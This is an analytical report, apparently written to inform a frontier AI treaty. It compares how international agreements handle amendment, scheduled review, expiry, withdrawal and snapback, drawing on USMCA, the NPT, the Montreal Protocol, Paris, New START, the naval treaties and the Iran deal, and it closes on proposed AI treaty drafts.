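The EU could do all this in just over eight months because it has a legislature. The institutions that had passed the Act amended it by majority vote, and the new text bound all 27 countries at once, without ratification. Changing a treaty's dates usually takes far longer. In 2012 the members of the Kyoto Protocol agreed on new emission limits for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment did not enter into force until the last day of 2020.

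Majority voting makes a law easier to reopen than a treaty. No member of Parliament could veto the delay, whereas under the Council of Europe's AI convention a single party could block any amendment. But a treaty member that cannot change the terms can leave or stop complying. Germany could not leave the AI Act without leaving the EU, and its companies would have faced regulators and courts if they had ignored the rules, so it had to bargain over machinery.

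The Commission also controls when a reopening starts, since only it can propose EU laws. It refused to reopen the Act in July 2025, and the text stayed closed until it changed its mind that November. Under most treaties, any member can propose an amendment, although the proposal may fail.

Fixed dates that depend on unfinished technical work would cause even more trouble in a treaty on frontier AI. Suppose the treaty required inspections to begin in 2029, but experts had not yet agreed how to measure the computing power used in a training run. Unlike the EU in 2026, the parties could not pass a quick amendment. They would probably let the date pass without inspections, and each government could decide for itself whether the others were in breach.

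## Scheduled reviews and built-in adjustment

No legislature can change a treaty's dates, but its members can agree in advance when and how they will reconsider its terms. The three governments in the North American trade agreement must decide together whether to extend it. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review how well it is working. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote to tighten its limits. Under the Paris Agreement, each government revises its own climate pledge every five years.

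Regular reviews help keep terms up to date, but they also create regular opportunities for hostage-taking, in which a government withholds something the others want until they concede something else. How much a government can gain this way depends on what the others would lose if the review failed.

### North America: one government can refuse renewal

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the NAFTA trade agreement on 1 July 2020. American negotiators first proposed that it expire after five years unless renewed. Canada and Mexico objected that this would discourage investment, and the three countries settled on a 16-year term with a review after six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

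The clause, which appears in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), works as follows:

- On 1 July 2026 the three trade ministers meet for a "joint review", and each head of government confirms in writing whether they want another 16-year term.
- If all three confirm, the term becomes 16 years longer and the next review takes place within six years.
- If any of them does not, the agreement stays in force, but the ministers must review it every year until it expires on 1 July 2036. The three leaders can still extend it at any time by confirming in writing.

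Any party can also leave on six months' notice, whatever happens at the reviews.

On this schedule, an agreement that passes every review always has at least ten years left. After a failed review, the remaining time shrinks each year. A carmaker that needs twelve years to recover the cost of a factory therefore has reason to hesitate to build one as soon as one government declines to extend the agreement, even though no tariff has changed. This hurts Canada and Mexico more than the United States, which buys most of their exports.

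On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted to renew the USMCA. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer announced that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form".

Seven months earlier, in his *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (Greer, 2025), Greer had promised to recommend renewal only if the other governments resolved a long list of American complaints. Canada was to open its dairy market further, change its laws on online streaming and news, and end provincial bans on American alcohol. Mexico was to enforce its labour laws better, change its energy policies and use fewer parts from outside North America. Both were to move closer to American policy on tariffs, export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

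Some of these complaints were about promises in the agreement, but others had little to do with it. The US government had wanted this kind of leverage from the start. Greer quoted Robert Lighthizer, the previous Trump administration's trade representative, who had told Congress that the clause would keep the United States from having "permanently given away its economic leverage".

Mexico made concessions before the review, including changes to its intellectual property and customs rules. Canada resisted and walked out of formal talks in August. The United States then imposed 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*), and Canada retaliated with its own tariffs.

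Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney accused Washington of trying to limit Canada's freedom to make trade agreements with other countries and of threatening its protections for language and culture. Greer disputed parts of this account, according to *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026). In November, Canada's chief negotiator told members of parliament to prepare for trade with the United States that is not fully tariff-free.

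The review clause is only partly responsible for this. The new tariffs rest on separate American laws, and President Trump first imposed tariffs on both neighbours in February 2025, long before the review. The United States could also have threatened to leave the agreement on six months' notice. But the clause made pressure easier to apply, because a government can decline to renew without breaching or leaving the agreement, and can do so again every year.

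The value of a renewal also rises as expiry approaches. Suppose the agreement is worth 100 a year to Canada, an extension would add 16 years from 2036, and Canada discounts future benefits at 5% a year. The extension was worth about 665 in July 2026 and, if every review fails, will be worth about 1,030 in July 2035. But the ten years left after the 2026 review let Canada and Mexico wait for a different American president. Trump leaves office in January 2029, when the agreement will still have more than seven years to run.

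Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) describes the review as a procedural success that regrettably became entangled with tariffs, border security, fentanyl and migration. It recommends limiting future reviews to how well the agreement works and how to improve it. That would be sensible, but a government with a veto has little reason to use it only on subjects that other governments consider appropriate.

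The process did make the American government consult. It received 1,514 written comments and heard nearly 150 witnesses. Many wanted to extend the agreement, and nearly all wanted to change it. A technology industry group proposed adding an annex on AI, with a forum for coordinating policy, if the governments reopened the digital rules. Finke warns that an expiry date with a vote on renewal gives interest groups a moment to organise around, which fairly describes these hearings.

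By late September the three governments had not set a date for the first annual review. Greer suggested in early December that they might reach an interim deal around the G20 summit in Miami, though technical talks could continue afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026). All three must approve formal changes to the text. Any that require a new American law would go to Congress without the fast-track rules, which lapsed in 2021.

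### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: failure without expiry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and the other members promise never to acquire them. Members hold a review conference every five years to examine how well everyone has kept their promises and try to agree on next steps. The treaty has no end date, so these conferences do not decide whether it continues. Their rules allow a vote as a last resort, but members have treated consensus as essential for a final document.

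The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last agreed on a final document at a review conference in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May in New York and also failed. Its president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, produced four versions of the text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last dropped the first version's references to the urgency of disarmament, a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

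Members still disagreed over a paragraph declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping this language, diplomats told the Arms Control Association for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward, so formally nobody blocked it. Russia alone blocked consensus in 2022, but this time several countries were prepared to do so, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

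On the last day, the United States tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by proposing to adopt them separately. Japan agreed, but China objected that this was a selective approach to a package. Russia also objected, and the paragraphs failed along with the rest of the package.

At the 11th NPT Review Conference, the American delegate accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Either country could block the draft document, and each cared more about one paragraph than about the rest of it. Neither risked much by blocking it, because the draft would have created no new legal obligations. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three failed conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. This is hard to arrange under consensus, because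 a government that cares enough about a regional dispute can hold up everything else.

The treaty's legal obligations, including those on inspections, survived all three failures. According to Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the members lost a chance in 2026 to reaffirm the commitments they had made by consensus in 1995, 2000 and 2010. The next conference is in 2031, when their most recent agreed plan will be 21 years old.

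Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but earlier failures give some reason to doubt this. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 also ended without a final document, yet members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the 2005 conference failed in the same way. However, there had never been three failures in a row, and a treaty can lose support for years before any member leaves it, so any damage would be hard to see in a list of members.

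### The Montreal Protocol: changing numbers by vote

When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had known about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica for only two years and were still arguing about its cause. Negotiators agreed to cut consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, in half by 1998. They expected to revise that target and created a quick way to do it.

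An **adjustment** changes the limits or dates for a chemical that the protocol already covers. A party proposes it at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it. That majority must include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the developed ones. The new limit binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

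An **amendment** adds a new chemical or a new kind of duty. It binds only the parties that ratify it.

If all 198 parties voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes. The United States and China together could not block one, even with dozens of allies among the developing countries. The double majority protects developed and developing countries as groups. About 50 parties count as developed, so around 25 of them could block an adjustment, and the 27 EU countries could do so alone.

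The parties have agreed every adjustment by consensus so far. The voting rule probably still influences the parties, because an isolated objector knows that the others can outvote it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia knew that the other states could not go ahead without its agreement.

Governments adopted adjustments and an amendment together at four meetings in the 1990s, so the speed of the two methods can be compared. The table shows the first two of these meetings and two later ones at which governments adopted only one or the other.

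| Meeting | Adjustment | Time until it applied | Amendment | Time until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | End the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving them | 8 months | Added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Developed countries end CFCs by 1996 | 10 months | Added methyl bromide and HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes | 19 months |
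| Montreal, September 2007 | End HCFCs about ten years earlier | 8 months | None | – |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None | – | Added HFCs, which warm the climate | 26 months |

The gap is wider than it appears in the table, because the adjustments applied to every party on the same day, while the amendments covered only the parties that had ratified them. The United States ratified the Kigali amendment in 2022, six years after its adoption.

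The Kigali Amendment was also slow to negotiate. Mauritius and Micronesia proposed limits on HFCs in 2009, but India and several Gulf states resisted opening formal negotiations until 2015. Hostage-taking is therefore possible in the Montreal Protocol, but mainly over which substances to add to the list. Once HFCs were on it, the parties could tighten the limits on them by adjustment, as with other listed substances.

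Three expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions and must assess it at least every four years. The scientific panel reports on the state of the ozone layer. The environmental effects panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects health, crops and ecosystems. The technology and economics panel examines which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Many of its experts come from companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know more about substitutes than governments do but also have money at stake.

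Governments vote on the limits, and the panels' reports narrow their disagreements. Before the London meeting, the scientists concluded that the 1987 cuts would not allow the Antarctic ozone layer to recover, and the technical experts found that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. These findings gave governments a reason to end CFCs and a date they could defend. The UN's scientific panel on AI also writes regular assessments, but no treaty limit depends on them.

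If a meeting of the Montreal Protocol's parties fails to agree, the existing cuts continue on schedule. Delay therefore helps opponents of stricter rules less than in talks where no rules exist yet.

The voting rule may not be the main reason the protocol succeeded. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and several of them expected to profit from the substitutes. The protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, and since 1991 a fund paid for by developed countries has covered developing countries' switching costs. In 2007 developing countries accepted earlier phase-out dates for HCFCs alongside a promise that this funding would be "stable and sufficient". This was also a bargain, but over the cost of the switch rather than an unrelated dispute.

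### The Paris Agreement: everyone revises alone

The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a new climate pledge every five years, and no other government has to approve it. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Two years before the pledges are due, the parties review their collective progress in a global stocktake. They completed the first in Dubai in 2023.

The rule against going backwards is weaker than it looks. The agreement provides that a new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the old one, where "shall" would have been more clearly binding, and no body can reject a pledge that falls short. A party may revise its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". In 2017 Trump administration officials argued over whether this wording allowed a country to lower its target, and some lawyers who had worked on the agreement thought it did.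 In 2020 Brazil kept its percentage target but raised its estimate of past emissions, which allowed it to emit more than before. It reversed the change in 2023.

Governments also submit late. Pledges for 2035 under the Paris Agreement were due by 10 February 2025, nine months before that year's climate conference in Belém, Brazil, and 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline. The UN's climate chief then asked for the pledges by September, in time for a UN report to the conference. By the end of that month, 64 parties had submitted. The number had passed 110 when the conference opened on 10 November and was about 120 when it closed. EU environment ministers agreed on the EU's pledge on 5 November, after negotiating through the night.

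The conference was more like a deadline than the February target, because a leader who arrived without a pledge would have had to explain why. If the UN wants pledges early enough to compare them, it needs an earlier event that leaders would be embarrassed to attend without a pledge.

Countries must still submit their next pledges if a stocktake fails, and if one government doesn't submit, the others' pledges remain in effect. A country that never submits a new pledge keeps its old target, but that target usually ends in 2030.

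A mild form of hostage-taking survives under the Paris Agreement, because many developing countries offer a stronger target on condition that richer countries help pay for it. The larger weakness is that the pledges are together too weak to meet the agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming would still reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if countries fully met their pledges.

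### Which design leaves the least to bargain with

The Paris Agreement gives governments the least room to withhold consent in order to win concessions, since no country's pledge needs another's approval, but it does so by giving up any common limit. That is tolerable for climate targets, because one country's cuts are useful even if its neighbour does nothing. The approach would suit frontier AI less well, because a government that restrained only its own developers would worry about falling behind a rival.

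Among the agreements that bind their members to common rules, the Montreal Protocol gives a single member the least bargaining power, because no one party can block an adjustment and the existing limits stay in force if the vote fails. An NPT member can block a review conference's final document, but the treaty stays in force regardless. A USMCA member has the most bargaining power, because it can refuse to extend the whole agreement.

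The Montreal Protocol adapts faster than the Paris Agreement or the USMCA. Proposed adjustments need six months' notice, and decisions take effect about eight months after they are made, so a new limit can apply worldwide in about fourteen months. A party to the Paris Agreement can raise its own pledge in a day, but the parties as a group update their pledges only every five years, and most updates arrive late. The USMCA has a fixed date for discussing changes but no quick way to make them.

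An adjustment rule works only if governments accept in advance that others may outvote them, and national law has to allow for this. The US Clean Air Act instructs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up American limits when the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten theirs, so Congress does not have to vote each time. The parties' ordinary decisions had no such provision behind them, and in 2006 an American appeals court ruled that their decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were political commitments that American judges could not enforce.

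## Expiry dates and withdrawal

A government that loses a vote under the Montreal Protocol can still leave the treaty on a year's notice. Most agreements allow withdrawal in a similar way, and many also end on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. Governments often cannot agree without an end date, even when they want the agreement to last.

### Why a shorter agreement is easier to reach

Two governments that want to cooperate have to agree on terms and then keep to them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a long future makes governments bargain harder, but also makes cheating less attractive because the other side can retaliate for years.

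In one of Fearon's examples, two governments are choosing between two deals and prefer different ones. Each loses 5 a year without an agreement, and its preferred deal is worth 1 a year more to it than the other deal. Both discount future benefits by 10% a year, so getting the preferred deal is worth an extra 1/0.1 = 10 in total. Since waiting loses 5 a year for a possible gain of 10, a government will keep waiting only if the other side is giving way at a rate of at least 0.5 a year. When both give way at exactly that rate, one of them concedes after a year on average, and 63% of such talks end within the first year. If the governments discount the future by only 5%, the gain doubles to 20 and the average wait doubles to two years.

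An end date shrinks the prize. If cooperation will stop in ten years whatever happens, winning is worth 6.3 at the start instead of 10, and less with every month of delay. The same calculation gives these results:

| Time until cooperation ends | Value of winning at the start | Talks that end within a year |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | 10 | 63% |
| 20 years | 8.6 | 69% |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 80% |
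| 5 years | 3.9 | 94% |

These figures describe the slowest talks the model allows, since one side may also concede at once. The model also leaves out compromise. Fearon acknowledges that if governments can split the difference, as real negotiators usually can, it is theoretically unclear whether a longer future delays agreement.

Fearon expects governments to bargain seriously only over terms they think they can enforce. When nobody can monitor compliance, he expects them to sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The AI summit declarations fit this description, although they could also be vague because the hosts wanted signatures.

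An end date may also encourage cheating. If inspectors need six months to detect a violation, a party can cheat in the last six months of a treaty without losing any cooperation under it. The other party can foresee this and cheat earlier, and in theory the whole agreement could unravel from the end backwards. Fearon gives this problem little weight, because the unravelling depends on both sides knowing exactly when cooperation will stop, and they don't know this if they might renew the treaty.

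### Insurance against an unknown future

Governments also choose end dates because they cannot foresee who will gain from an agreement. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries whose production was growing fast wanted room to expand. A limited term settled the argument, because the African countries could accept small quotas for a few years if they knew they could bargain again. Governments revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

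Governments negotiating over frontier AI would know even less about the future than the coffee exporters did. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state expecting to grow stronger will ask for either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out. Beijing has reason to prefer a short agreement if it expects its share of the world's computing power to rise, while Washington, which has the larger share now, has reason to prefer a long one.

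Koremenos also uses this argument to challenge Nyarko's finding that American treaties outlast executive agreements. Nyarko counted an agreement as having failed when it dropped off the government's list of treaties in force, but many agreements drop off because the parties intended them to end. On that measure, the four coffee agreements would count as failures, though cooperation continued for more than 25 years.

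### How many agreements have a way out

Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half have an end date, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on treaty design. A later chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), reports that 70% of the agreements let a party withdraw and 19% let a party suspend its obligations in an emergency. Only 13 of the 234 have no end date, withdrawal provision or emergency suspension provision.

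*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a sample of 142 agreements and found exit clauses in 86, or about 60%. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not, according to Helfer's summary in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Notice tended to be longer in agreements where members would be tempted to cheat, since a sudden exit does the most damage there. Finke calculates that a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile of the 86, so most of them require longer notice.

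Withdrawing from a treaty is uncommon. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties. Some were friendly, as when members left an old labour convention because they had joined its replacement. Other governments left to put pressure on the remaining members. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in 1977, complaining that it had become too political, and returned in 1980 after the organisation changed some of its practices.

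Arms control agreements are a harder test, because members fear for their security if others leave or cheat. Five of them had very different terms:

| Agreement | How long it was to last | How a party could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, or later if nobody gave notice | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
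| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No end date | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Separate end dates for each limit | No rule |

The three nuclear treaties have short notice periods, contrary to the pattern that Koremenos and Nau found. Governments seem unwilling to bind themselves for long where they think their survival could be at stake. Instead, they ask a departing state to give its reasons, but let that state judge whether those reasons are sufficient.

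### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a race to build battleships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave Japan six tons for every ten American tons. Japanese negotiators had asked for seven. American codebreakers learned from Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept six, so the American delegation held out for that. In return, the other powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

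Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In 1930 a treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller warships, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits for the three largest navies, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the original treaty in 1936. (Finke says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than 15 years.) This fits Fearon's model, in which a government with the worse half of a deal has more reason to abandon it. A limit on AI computing power that froze the present American and Chinese shares would give China about one unit for every five American units, a worse ratio than the one Japan rejected.

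During the notice period, governments mostly prepared for the battleship limits to end rather than breaking them. Japan had asked its designers for a giant battleship two months before it gave notice, but began building the *Yamato* only in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, compared with the treaty limit of 35,000. Japan had also designed a class of cruisers so that it could replace their six-inch guns with eight-inch ones, and did so after the limits had lapsed. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. Japan and Italy did cheat by building cruisers heavier than they admitted.

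The two years' notice worked as a warning, and no navy could get a head start in battleships. A treaty without an end date would probably not have kept Japan in, since by 1934 Japan had already occupied Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations.

### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date. It limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither country would need to build more missiles to get through them. In 2001 the United States wanted to build a defence against smaller hostile states, and tried to persuade Russia to change the treaty or abandon it jointly. Russia refused. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. Within two days of leaving the treaty, the United States broke ground on an interceptor base in Alaska.

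The notice period gave Russia time but no leverage, because the Americans wanted to end the limits, not renegotiate them. Russia reacted mildly at first, and the two presidents signed a short treaty on reducing warheads three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. But the day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

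The treaty lasted almost 30 years, longer than any other agreement in the table that has ended. The lack of an end date may have helped, because a government that wanted to end the treaty had to do so openly and take the blame. But it was also useful to both sides for most of that time, since neither had a missile defence that worked well.

### A permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have no end date. Other industrial countries, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and nuclear industries. After long bargaining, the superpowers agreed that the parties would meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

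The approaching date gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage. In January 1995 the United States stopped insisting on a right to leave the planned nuclear test ban after ten years. In April all five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none, with some exceptions. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, because Canada had already collected signatures from a majority of members in favour. The parties also adopted a stronger review process, a plan to finish the test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

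China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. The test ban has still not entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Countries without nuclear weapons had given up a bargaining chip they could have used again in exchange for promises they could not enforce. They may still have made the right choice. If the treaty had come up for renewal every few years, some of them would have had reason to keep a weapons programme in reserve in case their neighbours did the same.

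Members can also leave a permanent treaty. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors had asked to see two suspect sites. The United States opened talks, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, saying it had already served 89 days of its notice in 1993.

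Whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid depends on whether its 1993 suspension revoked its original notice. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites a Vienna Convention rule that lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. If the suspension was a revocation, North Korea needed to give new notice and would have stayed a member until April 2003. The other parties have never settled the question, and the usual count of 191 members still includes North Korea. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The dispute had no visible effect on its programme, but it let the other parties avoid accepting that a state could break the treaty in secret and then leave without consequences.

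### New START's last five years

The main American and Russian treaties on nuclear missiles have had end dates. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, expired in December 2009 before its replacement was ready. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, American inspectors could not visit Russian nuclear bases for more than a year, losing access that many experts described as "the holy grail".

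New START closed the gap on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. In late 2019 Russia offered to extend it without conditions, but the Trump administration held out for a wider deal that would include China and cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. It had not secured one when Trump left office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to end. President Biden agreed to the full five-year extension within a week, and it took effect two days before the deadline. The United States gained nothing from holding out, and Biden had no time to seek better terms.

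New START's limits lasted longer than the means of checking them. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, and on 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation. The treaty did not provide for suspension, and the United States called it legally invalid and responded by withholding data on its own forces. Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal because it let Russia keep inspectors out without releasing the United States from the limits.

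Putin promised to respect the limits anyway. The US State Department could not be sure without inspections, but it reported in January 2025 that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number at times in 2024. In 2023, a commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States prepare to put more warheads on its existing missiles. This resembles the naval powers' behaviour before 1937, when they planned for what they would do after expiry but mostly kept within the main limits until then. The war in Ukraine explains the collapse of inspections better than the end date does.

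In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not make an agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a new and better treaty. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the Americans did.

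Such informal restraint has lasted before. When the SALT I limits on missile launchers expired in 1977, both governments announced that they would continue to observe them. They later treated SALT II, which the United States never ratified, in much the same way, until President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. But satellites could count the launchers that SALT limited, whereas counting the warheads inside a missile requires an on-site inspection, which neither government now has a right to conduct.

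Because New START had an end date, it lapsed without either government giving notice or citing extraordinary events. Trump only had to leave Putin's offer unanswered, which is politically easier than giving notice of withdrawal, as President George W. Bush had to do in 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty.

### Sunset clauses in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political commitment and not a treaty. Many of its limits, and some related UN restrictions, had their own sunset clauses:

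- The UN's restrictions on arms sales to Iran ended after five years, and those on its missile programme after eight.
- Iran could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years.
- It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kg of it, for 15 years.
- Inspectors could monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and its uranium mining for 25.

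The agreement depended on its expiry dates, as one would expect from Fearon's and Koremenos's arguments. The dates were also its weakest point politically. President Obama conceded in 2015 that in years 13 to 15, the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. Supporters answered that Iran's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build a bomb had no end date.

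Trump gave the sunset clauses as one of his reasons for leaving the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, although the deal would have capped enrichment at 3.67% until 2031. The withdrawal was meant partly to stop Iran from expanding enrichment after the limits expired, but Iran did so years before they were due to expire. Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, so the deal might not have survived even with permanent limits.

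### Snapback, or the veto in reverse

Western governments had foreseen that Iran might break the deal and that Russia or China would then veto new UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, dealt with this through a procedure known as snapback:

1. A government in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is significantly failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
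3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, all the earlier UN sanctions return.

New sanctions normally need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. Under snapback, the members that wanted to keep sanctions off had to meet those conditions instead. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. But this power was also due to expire, on 18 October 2025.

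The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, the Council's president took no action, and almost every government ignored the American announcement that sanctions had returned. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They could not wait much longer, because snapback's 30-day process had to end before 18 October and Russia would take over the Security Council's presidency on 1 October. They offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed on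 new arrangements with the inspectors, but the three countries considered this insufficient.

The resolution to keep sanctions lifted received four votes on 19 September, with nine against and two abstentions, so the Europeans did not need a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension without the European conditions failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

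The expiry date gave Iran a reason to delay, because the threat would lapse if it held out until 18 October. The Europeans had to carry out the threat before then or lose it. Once they had carried it out, they had little left to offer or withhold, and in November Iran declared its September arrangement with the inspectors void.

Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force. They argue that the Europeans should first have completed the deal's dispute procedure, and that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, for example by keeping sanctions in 2023 that they had promised to lift. The Europeans reply that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, and that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant. The Europeans have the better case on the wording, since the resolution does not make the dispute procedure a condition. In October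 2025 the three governments told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, and Russia and China have opposed reviving the committee that supervised the old sanctions.

The EU restored its own sanctions on Iran within days, while Russia and China continue to trade with Iran as before. Snapback could stop them from vetoing the sanctions but could not make them enforce them. Resolution 2231 also did not assign anyone to decide whether a notification was valid. Nearly all the Council's members rejected a notification in 2020 and most accepted one in 2025, so in practice its validity depended on how many governments agreed with the sender.

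## Clauses for a frontier AI agreement

The two fullest drafts of an AI treaty contain many devices from arms control agreements, including the clause that lets a state leave by citing extraordinary events. Snapback is one of the few they leave out. Proposals for AI agreements differ on how long an agreement should last, who should be able to change its limits and how hard it should be to leave.

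### What the proposals contain

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and inspectors would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

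The website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, has a related draft called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same training limits but a larger governing council. Finke assumes a simpler agreement, in which China and the members of NATO cap training compute, and focuses on how that agreement should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Finke |
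|---|---|---|---|
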